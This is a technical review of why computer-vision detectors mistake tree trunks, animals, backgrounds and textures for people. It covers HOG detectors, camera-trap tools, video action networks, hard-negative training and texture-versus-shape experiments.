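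A pendulum that turned in full circles, always in the same direction, produced the square grid that the method uses to identify dogs. A somersaulting Marine also keeps turning in one direction, so the method might have labelled him as a dog. It would label someone standing still or sitting as "other", because they would have no rhythm. A method that relies on gait is therefore likely to miss people who are not walking or running, even if it rarely mistakes a vehicle for a person.

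### Recognising movement from a few dots

People can recognise human movement from very little information. In a *point-light display*, the viewer sees only a few bright dots on a moving person's joints, against a dark background. A single frame looks like scattered dots, but most viewers recognise the action once the dots move.

In *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action*, Han, Wang and Zhang (2024) tested whether neural networks could do this too. They trained networks to recognise ten actions, such as sitting down and standing up, in ordinary videos. They then replaced the people in new videos with dots and gave the same task to the networks and to 88 human volunteers. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the hardest version shown here, the dots jumped to a new position along the limbs in every frame, so no single dot followed the body's movement.

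| Correct answers | Ordinary video | 26 dots | 6 dots | 8 jumping dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 98.0% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 80.3% |
| Six standard networks | 98.6–99.0% | 28.0–78.0% | 18.5–55.7% | 10.5–20.3% |
| Motion Perceiver | 96.5% | 72.2% | 69.0% | 49.7% |

The six standard networks matched the volunteers on ordinary video but fell far behind on dots. On six-dot videos, Motion Perceiver, a network that Han and colleagues designed to use only the movement of image patches, did better than the standard networks but worse than the volunteers. When they trained it on six-dot videos, it reached 95%, so the dots contained enough information.

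The standard networks did use movement, since they got only 23% to 53% right when Han and colleagues shuffled the images of the ordinary videos into a random order. White dots on black look nothing like the training videos, and that alone could explain much of the drop in accuracy on the dot videos. But the networks had not learned to recognise movement separately from appearance. Retraining them on videos that showed only the direction and speed of movement did not solve this. They scored above 98% on new videos of that kind, yet five of the six were no better than chance with six dots.

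These results are for networks in common use up to 2024, and newer ones may do better. The experiment was also about human actions, so it does not show whether a network would mistake a dog's dots for a person's.

### Video networks that rely on the background

Han and colleagues trained on videos of actions that depend little on the setting. In most video collections, the action is easy to guess from the setting, since people usually skate on ice and cook in kitchens. A network trained on such collections can use the setting as a shortcut feature and learn little about movement.

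Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, measured this with videos in which software had cut out a person and placed them in front of a background from a different action. A video might show someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Slow-Only, a video network choosing from 400 actions, named the person's action in 11.7% of these videos and the background's action in 26.2%.

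The effect was strongest for distinctive settings. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, received only the middle frame of each video. When the background came from a weather forecast, it predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time and the person's real action less than 4% of the time.

*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) reports a similar result for 32 actions that people find hard to recognise when the video frames are out of order. A video network called TimeSformer named the action correctly in 80.9% of the videos. When software erased the people and filled in the gaps, the network kept 77.0% of that accuracy, so it named the right action in about 62% of videos that no longer showed anyone. When the people remained and a single colour replaced everything else, it kept only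 23.4% of its original accuracy. This last result may understate what the network had learned about people, because a person on a plain background looks quite unlike the training videos.

Removing the background during training makes a network rely less on the setting, but it also lowers accuracy on ordinary videos, where the setting is often useful evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on cut-out people alone, using a smaller set of 50 actions. The share of mismatched videos in which it predicted the background's action fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. A network that received both the full video and the cut-out person was slightly more accurate than the original on ordinary videos, at 52.0%, but it still predicted the background's action in 19.6% of the mismatched ones.

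Zhou and colleagues found that more images per video also helped InternVL3, a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text and answers in text. It named the person's action more often and the background's less often. Larger versions of the model gave more correct answers but did not make fewer errors caused by the background. When choosing from five answers, even the largest version picked the background's action 48.4% of the time and the person's 45.7%.

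All these networks had to choose from a list of human actions, with no option for "nobody is there", so the tests do not measure how often a network would report a person in an empty scene. They do show that training on video does not guarantee that a network uses movement. A network trained to find people in street videos might learn that anything moving along a pavement is a person, and so report a dog as a person largely regardless of its gait.

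### Animals and people in camera traps

Most person detectors analyse one image at a time. Some pedestrian detectors also use *optical flow*, a measure of how each part of the scene moves between images, but its benefit shrank as single-image detectors improved. Camera traps and many home security cameras usually use movement only to decide when to take a picture or run the detector.

The user guide for MegaDetector warns that the program can find only what is visible in a single image. Its example is a herd of caribou moving along the horizon, which MegaDetector would probably miss because each animal is just a tiny dot. Because MegaDetector uses only single images, an animal's gait cannot cause it to mistake the animal for a person. If it labels a bear on its hind legs as a person, the cause must be how the bear and its surroundings look in that image.

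Some camera-trap programs do compare images to find movement. *PARDINUS* (2023) describes one called Animal Scanner, which divides the images in a sequence into blocks and looks for blocks that differ from the same part of the other images. A neural network then uses the appearance of the changed regions to label them as human, animal or empty.

This makes the program sensitive to moving vegetation. According to *Animal Scanner*, the article that presents it, the program labelled 88.7% of sequences correctly at a site with mostly animals, 54.4% at a site with moving grass, and 33.9% at one with swaying treetops. It found all the animals at both windy sites, but it also reported an animal or a person in about 46% of the empty sequences with moving grass and 69% of those with swaying trees. The published results combine the two labels, so they don't show how often the program reported a person.

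The same problem affects the most useful figures for MegaDetector. Fennell et al. compared its output with human labels for 159,272 images from a park in British Columbia. At a threshold of 0.9, it reported a person in 617 (0.7%) of the 85,082 images without one. Those 85,082 images included animals, vehicles and empty scenes, and Fennell et al. do not say how many of the 617 errors fell into each group. If all 617 were among the 19,120 animal images, MegaDetector mistook about 3% of the animal images for people, but the true figure is probably lower.

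MegaDetector missed people far more often than it detected people who weren't there, although the opposite could be true at a site with few visitors. Fennell et al. say that most of the 3,915 images in which it missed a person showed only a foot, a hand or a backpack at the edge. Camera traps often take such images because they may trigger just as someone enters or leaves the view. The trigger works correctly, but the image shows too little of the person for the detector to recognize.

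When researchers name the cause of a false positive, it is usually a stationary object with a misleading shape. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019), which presented MegaDetector, Beery, Morris and Yang found that an early version mistook branches and rocks for animals in pictures from Idaho. *GreenCrossingAI* mentions sticks, and boulders that resemble tortoise shells. In *Habitat sharing and interspecies interactions in caves used by bats*, a study in the Republic of Congo, MegaDetector falsely reported animals or people in 2.3% of photographs, and the researchers cite parts of the landscape as a cause. MegaDetector also missed fast-moving bats. The published figures from this study and the one from British Columbia do not show how often MegaDetector labelled an animal as a person.

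These errors have been hard to remove by changing the threshold. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) write in *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images* that MegaDetector is still the main tool for removing empty pictures, but that users struggle to choose a suitable threshold.

Comparing pictures from the same camera can also reduce the errors. The MegaDetector guide recommends a step that removes frequent false detections by looking for boxes that keep appearing in the same place, since most animals and people move and a rock does not. Unless someone checks the boxes first, this step could also remove a person or an animal that rests in one spot for a long time.

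There is reasonable evidence that detectors confuse objects with animals or people because of their shape, but little evidence that they mistake animals for people because of how they move. Cutler and Davis used generated images to show that a swinging pendulum can match the pattern of a human walk, but their video tests included no trotting or hopping animals. This could be tested directly by running a detector that uses several images on videos of such animals, first with the images in order and then with them shuffled. If the detector reported a person only when the images were in order, movement would be the likely cause. If it still reported a person after shuffling, the cause would more likely be the animal's shape or the background.

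## Tree trunks and leaves mistaken for pedestrians

Tree trunks are among the best-documented objects that detectors mistake for people. Kim and colleagues trained a forest detector only on standing people, and it mistook trunks for people. Engineers at Intel found the same error in street scenes. The cause is easiest to trace in an older kind of detector, whose features are simple enough to calculate by hand.

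### How the HOG detector works

*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) introduced the *histogram of oriented gradients*, or HOG, which describes an image patch by the directions and strengths of its edges. HOG separated people from background almost perfectly on an existing pedestrian collection, so Dalal and Triggs released a harder one with more than 1,800 images of people.

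Their detector examines a window 64 pixels wide and 128 pixels tall. At each pixel, it measures how quickly the brightness *I* changes from left to right and from top to bottom:

$$g_x = I(x+1,y) - I(x-1,y), \qquad g_y = I(x,y+1) - I(x,y-1)$$

The strength of the edge at that pixel is $\sqrt{g_x^2+g_y^2}$, and the ratio of $g_y$ to $g_x$ gives its direction. HOG ignores which side of the edge is brighter, so a dark coat against a pale wall gives the same result as a pale coat against a dark hedge.

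The detector divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels, which makes 8 columns and 16 rows. Each cell has nine totals, one for every 20 degrees of edge direction, and each pixel adds its edge strength to the total for its direction. Pixels near a boundary split their contribution between neighbouring totals. The totals show how much edge a cell contains in each direction, but not exactly where in the cell the edge lies.

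Edges are stronger in sunlight than in shade, so the detector rescales the totals. It groups the cells into overlapping blocks of two by two, lists the 36 totals of each block as a vector *v*, and divides them by the vector's length:

$$v' = \frac{v}{\sqrt{\lVert v \rVert^2 + \epsilon^2}}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero in blank areas. The standard version also caps each result at 0.2 and rescales again, which limits the influence of any single strong edge. A window has 7 × 15 overlapping blocks of 36 numbers each, or 3,780 numbers in total. These contain no colour and little detail finer than a cell.

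A *linear classifier* turns them into a score. It multiplies each number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and adds a constant *b*:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{3780} w_i x_i + b$$

Training sets the weights so that windows with people score above zero and other windows score below. The detector searches a whole photograph by moving the window across it in small steps, then repeats the search on shrunken copies so that larger people also fit in the window.

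### Why a trunk gets a high score

Suppose a trunk has a brightness of 60 and the sky behind it 180. Along each side of the trunk, $g_x$ is 120 or −120 and $g_y$ is zero. The difference shows up in two pixels per row, so a cell containing the edge gets a total of 8 × 2 × 120 = 1,920 for vertical edges and nothing for other directions. In a block where two stacked cells contain the edge and the other two are blank, rescaling turns both totals into 0.71. At dusk, with brightnesses of 30 and 50, the totals are only 320, but rescaling again gives 0.71, so a faint trunk gets nearly the same description as a high-contrast one.

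The sides of a standing person produce vertical edges, and the classifier learns positive weights for them. A tree trunk produces long, clean vertical edges in the same cells. Its width hardly matters, because in one of the shrunken copies of the image its sides will be about as far apart as a person's. Unlike a person, the trunk continues above and below the window, but the classifier receives only what is inside the window.

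Dalal and Triggs found that their classifier relied mainly on a person's outline, especially around the head, shoulders and feet. It mostly gave negative weights to vertical edges inside the body, presumably because this helped it reject long vertical lines. A trunk with rough bark would therefore score lower than one with smooth bark.

The table gives an invented example with only four features, each between 0 and 1, and a constant of −2.5. The weights are in the column headings.

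| Window | Sides (2) | Head and shoulders (2) | Legs (1) | Vertical edges inside (−1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person standing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Person under an umbrella | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Smooth trunk | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Leafy bush | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.3 |

The trunk has almost nothing that resembles a head, but a linear classifier only adds up the scores from each part of the image, so a perfect match at the sides can make up for the missing head. The trunk also scores higher than the person under the umbrella, so any threshold that rejects the trunk will miss that person.

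Leaves probably get high scores for a different reason. The detector examines so many patches that, in a street lined with trees, a few patches of leaves will have edges in the right places by chance. A typical patch scores low, like the bush in the table, because its edges point in all directions. But rescaling gives even a faint leaf texture as much total strength as the outline of a coat. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, a window that moves 8 pixels at a time has 3,285 positions, before counting the shrunken copies of the image. To average one false positive per ten images, the detector can mistake only about one empty window in 33,000 for a person.

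### Turning features back into images

Mistaking a tree trunk for a pedestrian is one of the easiest detector errors to explain. In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) examined high-scoring false positives from a HOG detector called the *deformable parts model*. This detector has separate templates for parts of an object and lets them shift a little. It had mistaken cherries for people, buses for chairs and a stretch of water for a car. To find out why, they turned the HOG descriptions of these image patches back into pictures.

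Many different images have the same HOG description, so no formula can recover the original. Vondrick and colleagues instead used about a million image patches to build a dictionary of roughly a thousand pairs, each made up of a small picture and its matching HOG pattern. Given a new description *y*, their program looks for a mixture of a few HOG patterns that comes close to it:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha} \lVert V\alpha - y \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |\alpha_i| \le \lambda$$

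The columns of *V* are the HOG patterns, α holds the amount of each, and the limit λ keeps most amounts at zero. The program then mixes the matching pictures, the columns of *U*, in the same amounts, so the reconstructed image is $U\alpha^*$. It reconstructs areas of 5 by 5 cells this way, averages them where they overlap, and takes less than two seconds.

One photograph shows a man in a room too dark for the background to be visible. The reconstruction shows a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him, because rescaling had strengthened their faint edges. In reconstructions of the detector's false positives, the cherries looked like a person and the water looked like a car. The detector had given high scores to descriptions that resembled those of its targets.

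The reconstructions are informative only if they preserve what the descriptions contain, so Vondrick and colleagues tested them on people. They reconstructed 2,000 image patches of objects from 20 categories and asked online workers to name each object's category from the reconstruction alone. For comparison, other participants saw the usual diagram of HOG features, in which small strokes in each cell show the edge directions.

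| What people saw | Correct, all categories | Correct, person |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 5% |
| HOG diagram, online workers | 19.1% | 30.1% |
| HOG diagram, computer vision PhD students | 23.3% | 37.5% |
| Reconstruction, online workers | 38.3% | 67.6% |

The categories that people recognised most easily also tended to be the easiest for detectors to find, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The figure for "person" may be somewhat inflated, because anyone inclined to see people in vague shapes would often have given that answer.

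A second experiment suggests that they are. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), an extended version of the earlier paper, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues had people do the detector's job. For each of several categories, they took about 5,000 of the parts model's highest-scoring windows, about a fifth of which contained the object, and had 25 people judge an image reconstructed from each window's HOG description. The participants ranked the windows about as well as the detector for cars, slightly better for chairs and slightly worse for people. Vondrick and colleagues attribute the result for people to a human tendency to see people in abstract drawings. When participants judged chairs from the original photographs, they were nearly perfect, so the HOG descriptions had lost a lot of useful information.

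### Whether more data could remove such errors

Vondrick and colleagues concluded in 2012 that "the features are to blame" and that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove these false positives. In 2015, they limited this conclusion to "these particular failures". The argument holds when two images have identical features. If a bunch of cherries and a person had the same 3,780 feature values, every classifier using those values would give them the same score, however much data it had trained on.

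The experiments show only that the two look alike to human viewers after reconstruction. The reconstructions lose some fine detail that HOG retains, and in one comparison, a much slower method that ran for days recovered more of it. A classifier could use this detail even if nobody can see it in the reconstruction. The dictionary also consists of patterns common in ordinary photographs, which may make an ambiguous description look more like a familiar object than it should. The participants did slightly worse than the detector at finding people, so their performance can't be the upper limit of what HOG allows.

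Studies of training data support part of the conclusion. For *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015), Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues collected about ten times as many examples as a standard benchmark had for 11 categories, including buses, horses and sofas. Detectors that used whole-object HOG templates improved little beyond about ten templates with 100 examples each. Even at the rate for motorbikes, which improved fastest, reaching an average precision of 95% would take about a trillion examples. Adding more images without the object also made little difference once there were enough of them. Similarly, *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) reports that a parts-based car detector trained on a whole dataset did only 1% better than one trained on a third of it.

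But Zhu and colleagues did not blame HOG. On buses, detectors that shared parts between templates raised average precision from 56% to about 64% with the same features. On faces, a parts model trained on fewer than 200 examples reached 91%, compared with 76% for whole-face templates trained on 900. Hand-marked facial landmarks helped the parts model, and a version that had to find the parts itself reached only 79%. These results show that detectors can get more out of HOG than whole-object templates do. They are weaker evidence about the detector that mistook cherries for people, because it already used parts.

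Results for pedestrians are stronger evidence against blaming the features alone. *Filtered Channel Features for Pedestrian Detection* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2015) describes a detector called Checkerboards, which uses a simpler form of HOG and three colour measurements. It filters these with 61 small filters that each compare neighbouring areas, then passes the results to thousands of decision trees. Unlike a linear classifier, a decision tree can learn that vertical sides count only if something like a head is above them.

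Zhang and colleagues also trained the classifier on ten times as many images from the same videos. With trees two levels deep, the extra images raised the average miss rate from 32.9% to 37.0%. With trees four levels deep, they lowered it from 28.0% to 24.7%. The extra data therefore helped only when the classifier was complex enough to use it. The researchers concluded that HOG and colour features had "not yet saturated".

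The disagreement is partly over what counts as a feature. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (Benenson, Omran and colleagues, 2014) attributes most of a decade's progress to better features, and the 61 filters could be called better features too. If so, Vondrick and colleagues were right that detectors needed richer descriptions but wrong to expect little from learning algorithms, since an algorithm can build richer descriptions out of HOG. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by adding cherries to the training images as negative examples and checking whether the error disappears without the detector missing more people.

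### Sorting a street detector's errors by hand

Vondrick and colleagues chose striking false positives, but their selection does not show which objects cause the most errors. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), Zhang, Benenson and colleagues counted the false positives from Checkerboards, then the best detector on the Caltech benchmark, which consists of video filmed from a car in Los Angeles. They set the threshold to give one false positive per ten images, which produced 402 in the 4,024 test images. They then sorted these and 148 missed people by eye.

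The false positives fell into three groups: boxes on background, misplaced boxes that overlapped a labelled person, and labelling mistakes. Most of the misplaced boxes were second detections of someone the detector had already found. Background boxes were the largest group, and most were on vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving detectors a view of larger structures and a rough estimate of an object's height. Either could help with a trunk, which extends far higher than a person would at the same distance.

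The detector missed people for other reasons. Many were small or partly hidden. Small figures are often blurred or low in contrast too, but neither blur nor contrast was related to the detector's scores, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that small figures were hard to detect because they had too few pixels. The detector also gave low scores to cyclists and people seen from the side. Most people in the training images were walking along the pavement, parallel to the car, so the researchers suspected that the training images included too few cyclists and side views, and proposed adding examples from elsewhere.

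To see how much detectors could still improve, the researchers asked experts to mark the pedestrians in the same test images. The experts saw single images in random order so that, like the detectors, they could not use movement. When both found about 95% of the pedestrians, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts. These results date from 2015, before neural networks became the main method of pedestrian detection, but they show that single images contained enough information to avoid most of the errors.

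Motion information did little to improve the better detectors. Optical flow lowered the miss rate by 8 percentage points for an early detector that missed 45% of people, by 4 points for one that missed 35%, and by 1 point for Checkerboards, which missed 19%. One explanation is that motion mainly corrected errors that better single-image detectors no longer made. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody had redesigned the motion features for the newer detectors, so the small gain does not prove that motion can add only a little. In principle, a detector could tell a trunk from a pedestrian by waiting a few seconds to see whether it moves, as the driver of a parked car can.

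After this analysis, the researchers relabelled the benchmark. They told annotators to mark posters, statues and other human shapes as regions to ignore, along with crowds and areas where they couldn't rule out a person. A detector's score therefore doesn't change if it reports a statue. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, since a poster of a person does contain the image of a person. But a detector that scores well on the new labels might still make a car brake for a poster at a bus stop.

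Zhang and colleagues also used a neural network, VGG, to rescore the boxes that HOG-based detectors proposed. This greatly reduced background errors but slightly increased misplaced boxes. Rescoring and then correcting the boxes' positions lowered the average miss rate of their best detector from 12.9% to 10.0%, though background still caused most of the remaining errors. An older network, AlexNet, raised the same detector's miss rate to 17.2%, so learned features were not automatically better than HOG.

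### Training on the detector's own mistakes

The most direct remedy is *hard-negative training*. Developers first train the detector on people and random patches of background. Most of these patches show sky, road or wall, which are easy to reject, so the detector learns little about trunks. Developers then run it on images that contain no people, add every patch it mistakes for a person to the negative examples, and train again.

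Dalal and Triggs trained their detector this way, with one round of added examples. Zhang and colleagues used four rounds for the detectors in their 2015 study, adding 10,000 negatives in each and increasing the number of decision trees from 32 to 4,096 over the four rounds. The trunk and leaf errors in the later count therefore remained after hard-negative training.

The invented example above shows one reason. Training could push the trunk's score below zero by lowering the weight for the sides from 2 to 1.5. The trunk's score would fall from 0.3 to −0.2, but the score for the person under the umbrella would also fall, from 0.2 to −0.2, and the detector would miss them. The score for the person standing in the open would fall from 0.8 to 0.45. A real training procedure adjusts all the weights together and can recover part of the loss, for instance by relying more on the head. But if a person's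 head is hidden, there may be little left to distinguish them from a trunk.

Kozlov and Osokin (2018), in *Development of Real-time ADAS Object Detector for Deployment on CPU*, applied the method at Intel to a small neural network that detects vehicles and pedestrians for driver assistance and is fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Its typical high-confidence false positives were poles and tree trunks. They collected road images that contained such objects but no people or vehicles, so the images needed no labelling. They then added those in which the trained detector detected something with a confidence above 0.3 to the training set, which grew by about 30%.

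Their software normally skipped images without labelled objects, so they had to change it for the new images to have any effect. On the first attempt, false positives fell, but so did overall accuracy. Kozlov and Osokin suspected that the network was learning to filter out poles at the expense of recognising pedestrians. They solved this by halving the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the network.

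At one false positive per ten images, the miss rate then fell from 24% to 14%. Training on poles helped the detector find more people at the same false positive rate because lower scores for poles allow a lower threshold. If a pole scores 0.8 and a pedestrian 0.6, any threshold that reports the pedestrian also reports the pole. Once the pole's score drops to 0.5, a threshold of 0.55 reports only the pedestrian. Developers who kept the old threshold would see fewer false positives instead, and could miss more people if pedestrians' scores had also fallen.

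Average precision, which covers all thresholds, did not change. Kozlov and Osokin say the method lowers the confidence of strong false positives but does not eliminate them. They tested on private data and do not give separate results for poles, trunks and other objects. It is therefore unclear whether the improvement extended beyond the kinds of objects they had collected, and nothing in the method would make a detector trained to reject poles also reject statues or parasols.

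### Ghost detections and misplaced boxes

A second box around a real pedestrian would not make a car brake for nothing, but a box around a trunk might. Feifel and colleagues therefore sort false positives by fixed rules, which are quicker to apply than sorting hundreds of boxes by eye:

- A *scale error* is centred on a labelled pedestrian but has the wrong size. Its centre may be off by at most 20% of the pedestrian's width and height.
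- A *localisation error* is not centred on a pedestrian but has an intersection over union of at least 0.25 with one.
- Every other false positive is a *ghost detection*.

The distinction changes how detectors rank. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 of each of four designs. By the usual measure, which counts all false positives, the best design had an average miss rate of 9.1% and the worst 11.6%. When they counted only ghosts as false positives and only clearly visible people nearby as possible misses, those two designs had rates of 1.6% and 1.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The design that came second by the usual measure came last, at 2.8%. The lowest ghost rate mentioned earlier, 0.48 per image, came from the design that was worst by the usual measure.

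A team that picks a detector by its benchmark score could therefore get more false alarms from tree trunks than necessary. The study appeared online in November 2025, but it has a 2022 copyright date and compares its results with detectors from 2022 and earlier, so newer designs may produce fewer false alarms.

The rules also count a box around the lowest fifth of a pedestrian as a ghost, even though it contains the person's feet, because its overlap is only 0.2 and its centre is far from the pedestrian's. The rules use only the positions of the boxes, so they do not distinguish a trunk from a traffic light or a patch of leaves. To find out how many of the 0.48 ghosts per image were trunks, someone would still have to look at them, as Zhang and colleagues did.

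## Texture, outline and background as cues in neural networks

HOG features are simple enough that a researcher can work out by hand why a tree trunk scores like a person. A neural network learns its own features, and inspecting its millions of parameters does not show whether it reported a person because of an outline, the weave of a coat or the pavement below. Researchers therefore change one thing in an image and see how the network's answer changes. In the best-known experiment of this kind, they gave objects in images the surface textures of other objects.

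### The cue-conflict experiment

Image networks could recognise pictures with a scrambled layout but did badly on line drawings. These findings did not fit a common view in the 2010s that the networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether surface patterns mattered more than outlines. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CNNs are convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

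The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, chair and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. The four networks tested had classified all of these pictures correctly. The researchers then used a technique called *style transfer* to combine the pictures into 1,280 images, each with the outline of one category and the texture of another.

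Style transfer relies on the features of a neural network. If $F_{ik}$ is the strength of feature *i* at position *k*, the texture of a picture is summarised by

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

Because the sum runs over all positions, *G* records which features occur together but not where. The program adjusts an image until its *G* resembles that of the elephant skin, while other features still match the cat photograph at each position.

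Volunteers saw each image for 0.3 seconds, then clicked one of 16 category icons. The networks, which dated from 2012 to 2015, classified the same images. The table leaves out answers that matched neither the outline nor the texture.

| | Chose the outline's category | Chose the texture's category |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
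| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network design was responsible by repainting the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by outline 81% of the time. The design could therefore learn to use outlines, but training on ordinary photographs had not required it.

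They also used their networks as the first stage of an object detector and tested it on a benchmark whose categories include people. Average precision was 70.7 after ordinary training and 70.6 after training on repainted images alone, so classifying images by outline more often was evidently not enough to improve detection. Training on both kinds of image raised it to 74.0, and further training on ordinary photographs raised it to 75.1.

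### Removing one cue at a time

The experiment became the standard test of what image networks rely on. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to it. First, small shapes and colours could carry over from the texture pictures into the combined image. The texture picture for bottles, for example, showed many bottles side by side. Second, style transfer also covered the white background with texture, which gave texture more area than the object. Third, the icons that volunteers clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to judge by outline.

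*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) independently supports the second objection. It found that removing texture from the background made ordinary networks choose outlines more often, without any change to the networks themselves. The increase was about as large as the one from training on repainted images.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured the effect on accuracy. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up *local shape*, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting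 the image to grey. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained after each change.

| | 3 × 3 tiles | 6 × 6 tiles | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
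| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was weakened and nearly three quarters when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. However, a modern training procedure more than doubled the share of accuracy that the same design kept when images were cut into small tiles.

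The two losses are not directly comparable. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, whereas shuffling small tiles left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have caused a larger loss, but it would also have blurred the edges. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which could confuse a network for other reasons. Tests in which Burgert and colleagues weakened two cues at once give the conclusion some support. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

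### Why the two designs can disagree

A conflict test measures which cue determines a network's answer when texture and outline indicate different categories, while a suppression test measures whether the network still answers correctly when one cue is removed. Suppose a cat's fur adds 3 points to a network's score for "cat" and its outline adds 2, while no other category scores above 1. Without the fur, "cat" still wins by 2 to 1, and without the outline it wins by 3 to 1, so a suppression test would show that either cue alone is enough. But if the fur is replaced with elephant skin that adds 3 points to "elephant", then "elephant" beats "cat" by 3 to 2, and a conflict test would count a decision for texture.

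The designs also differ in what they count as texture and what they count as shape. Suppose a network recognises a bottle by the curve of its neck. A texture made of bottles contains dozens of such curves, and in the conflict test the answer "bottle" would be counted as a choice of texture. Shuffling small tiles would cut through the necks, and the resulting error would be counted as reliance on local shape. This difference could account for much of the disagreement over ResNet-50.

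*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, a 2026 study by Kim, Lee and colleagues, criticises both designs. When all the ImageNet categories were available, CNNs' answers matched the outline in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. The usual percentages are therefore based on a minority of the answers. They also do not show how well a network recognises either cue, because 8% correct on outlines and 2% on textures gives the same ratio as 80% and 20%. The researchers also argue that the test by Burgert and colleagues does not fully account for fine texture and still compares cues by ratios.

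Their own test uses separate images of shapes, such as clocks, and of textures, such as the surface of a strawberry. A network scores 1/*r* on an image if it ranks the correct category *r*-th, and its average score over all the shape or texture images is its sensitivity to that cue. Texture accounted for 49% of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images. But the shapes and textures come from different categories, so the result depends partly on whether categories such as clocks are easier to recognise than categories such as strawberries.

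### Where larger models stand

Large models trained on many more images seem to rely on shape more, as people do. CLIP came closest to people in the tests by Burgert and colleagues, keeping 75.8% of its accuracy with small tiles, compared with 76.3% for people. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* found that all tested versions of OpenCLIP, an open model of the same type, were more sensitive to shape than to texture. It found the same for all versions of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without text labels. On the older cue-conflict images, two of the three OpenCLIP versions showed no clear preference between the two.

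Training with language may be part of the reason. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly classified by texture in a conflict test with small images, and that language guidance during training shifted them markedly towards shape. The objections to conflict tests also apply here. DINOv2 also suggests that networks can come to rely on shape without language guidance.

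Geirhos, Burgert and their colleagues tested classifiers on 16 categories that do not include people. Small camera systems often run compact networks instead of large models. In the comparison by Burgert and colleagues, MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, had the lowest figures, keeping only 21.7% of its accuracy with small tiles and 76.1% with smoothed texture. If person detectors behave similarly, a cheap camera may be more easily misled by something that shares only a few details with a person.

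### Shortcut learning

In their 2020 article on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues place texture and background in a general theory. They distinguish four kinds of decision rule, illustrated here with invented examples for a person detector:

- Some rules fail even on the training images, such as "anything with a bright pixel is a person".
- Others work only on the training images, such as a rule that recognises the particular coats in them.
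- Shortcuts also work on new images from the same source, but fail elsewhere. An example is "an upright shape on a pavement is a person".
- The intended rule works in all these cases and on people in unfamiliar poses and places.

A shortcut can rely on a cue unrelated to the category. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did much worse on images from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

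Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on where people use the detector. A pavement is useful evidence of a person when the detector is in a car in a city, but poor evidence when it is on a rescue drone in a forest. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not remove the problem, because they still contain natural associations, such as cows with grass. They also present the cat with elephant skin as an example of a shortcut. If Burgert and colleagues are right, the network may have relied on small shapes instead of texture, so that example needs correcting, but the definition of a shortcut still holds.

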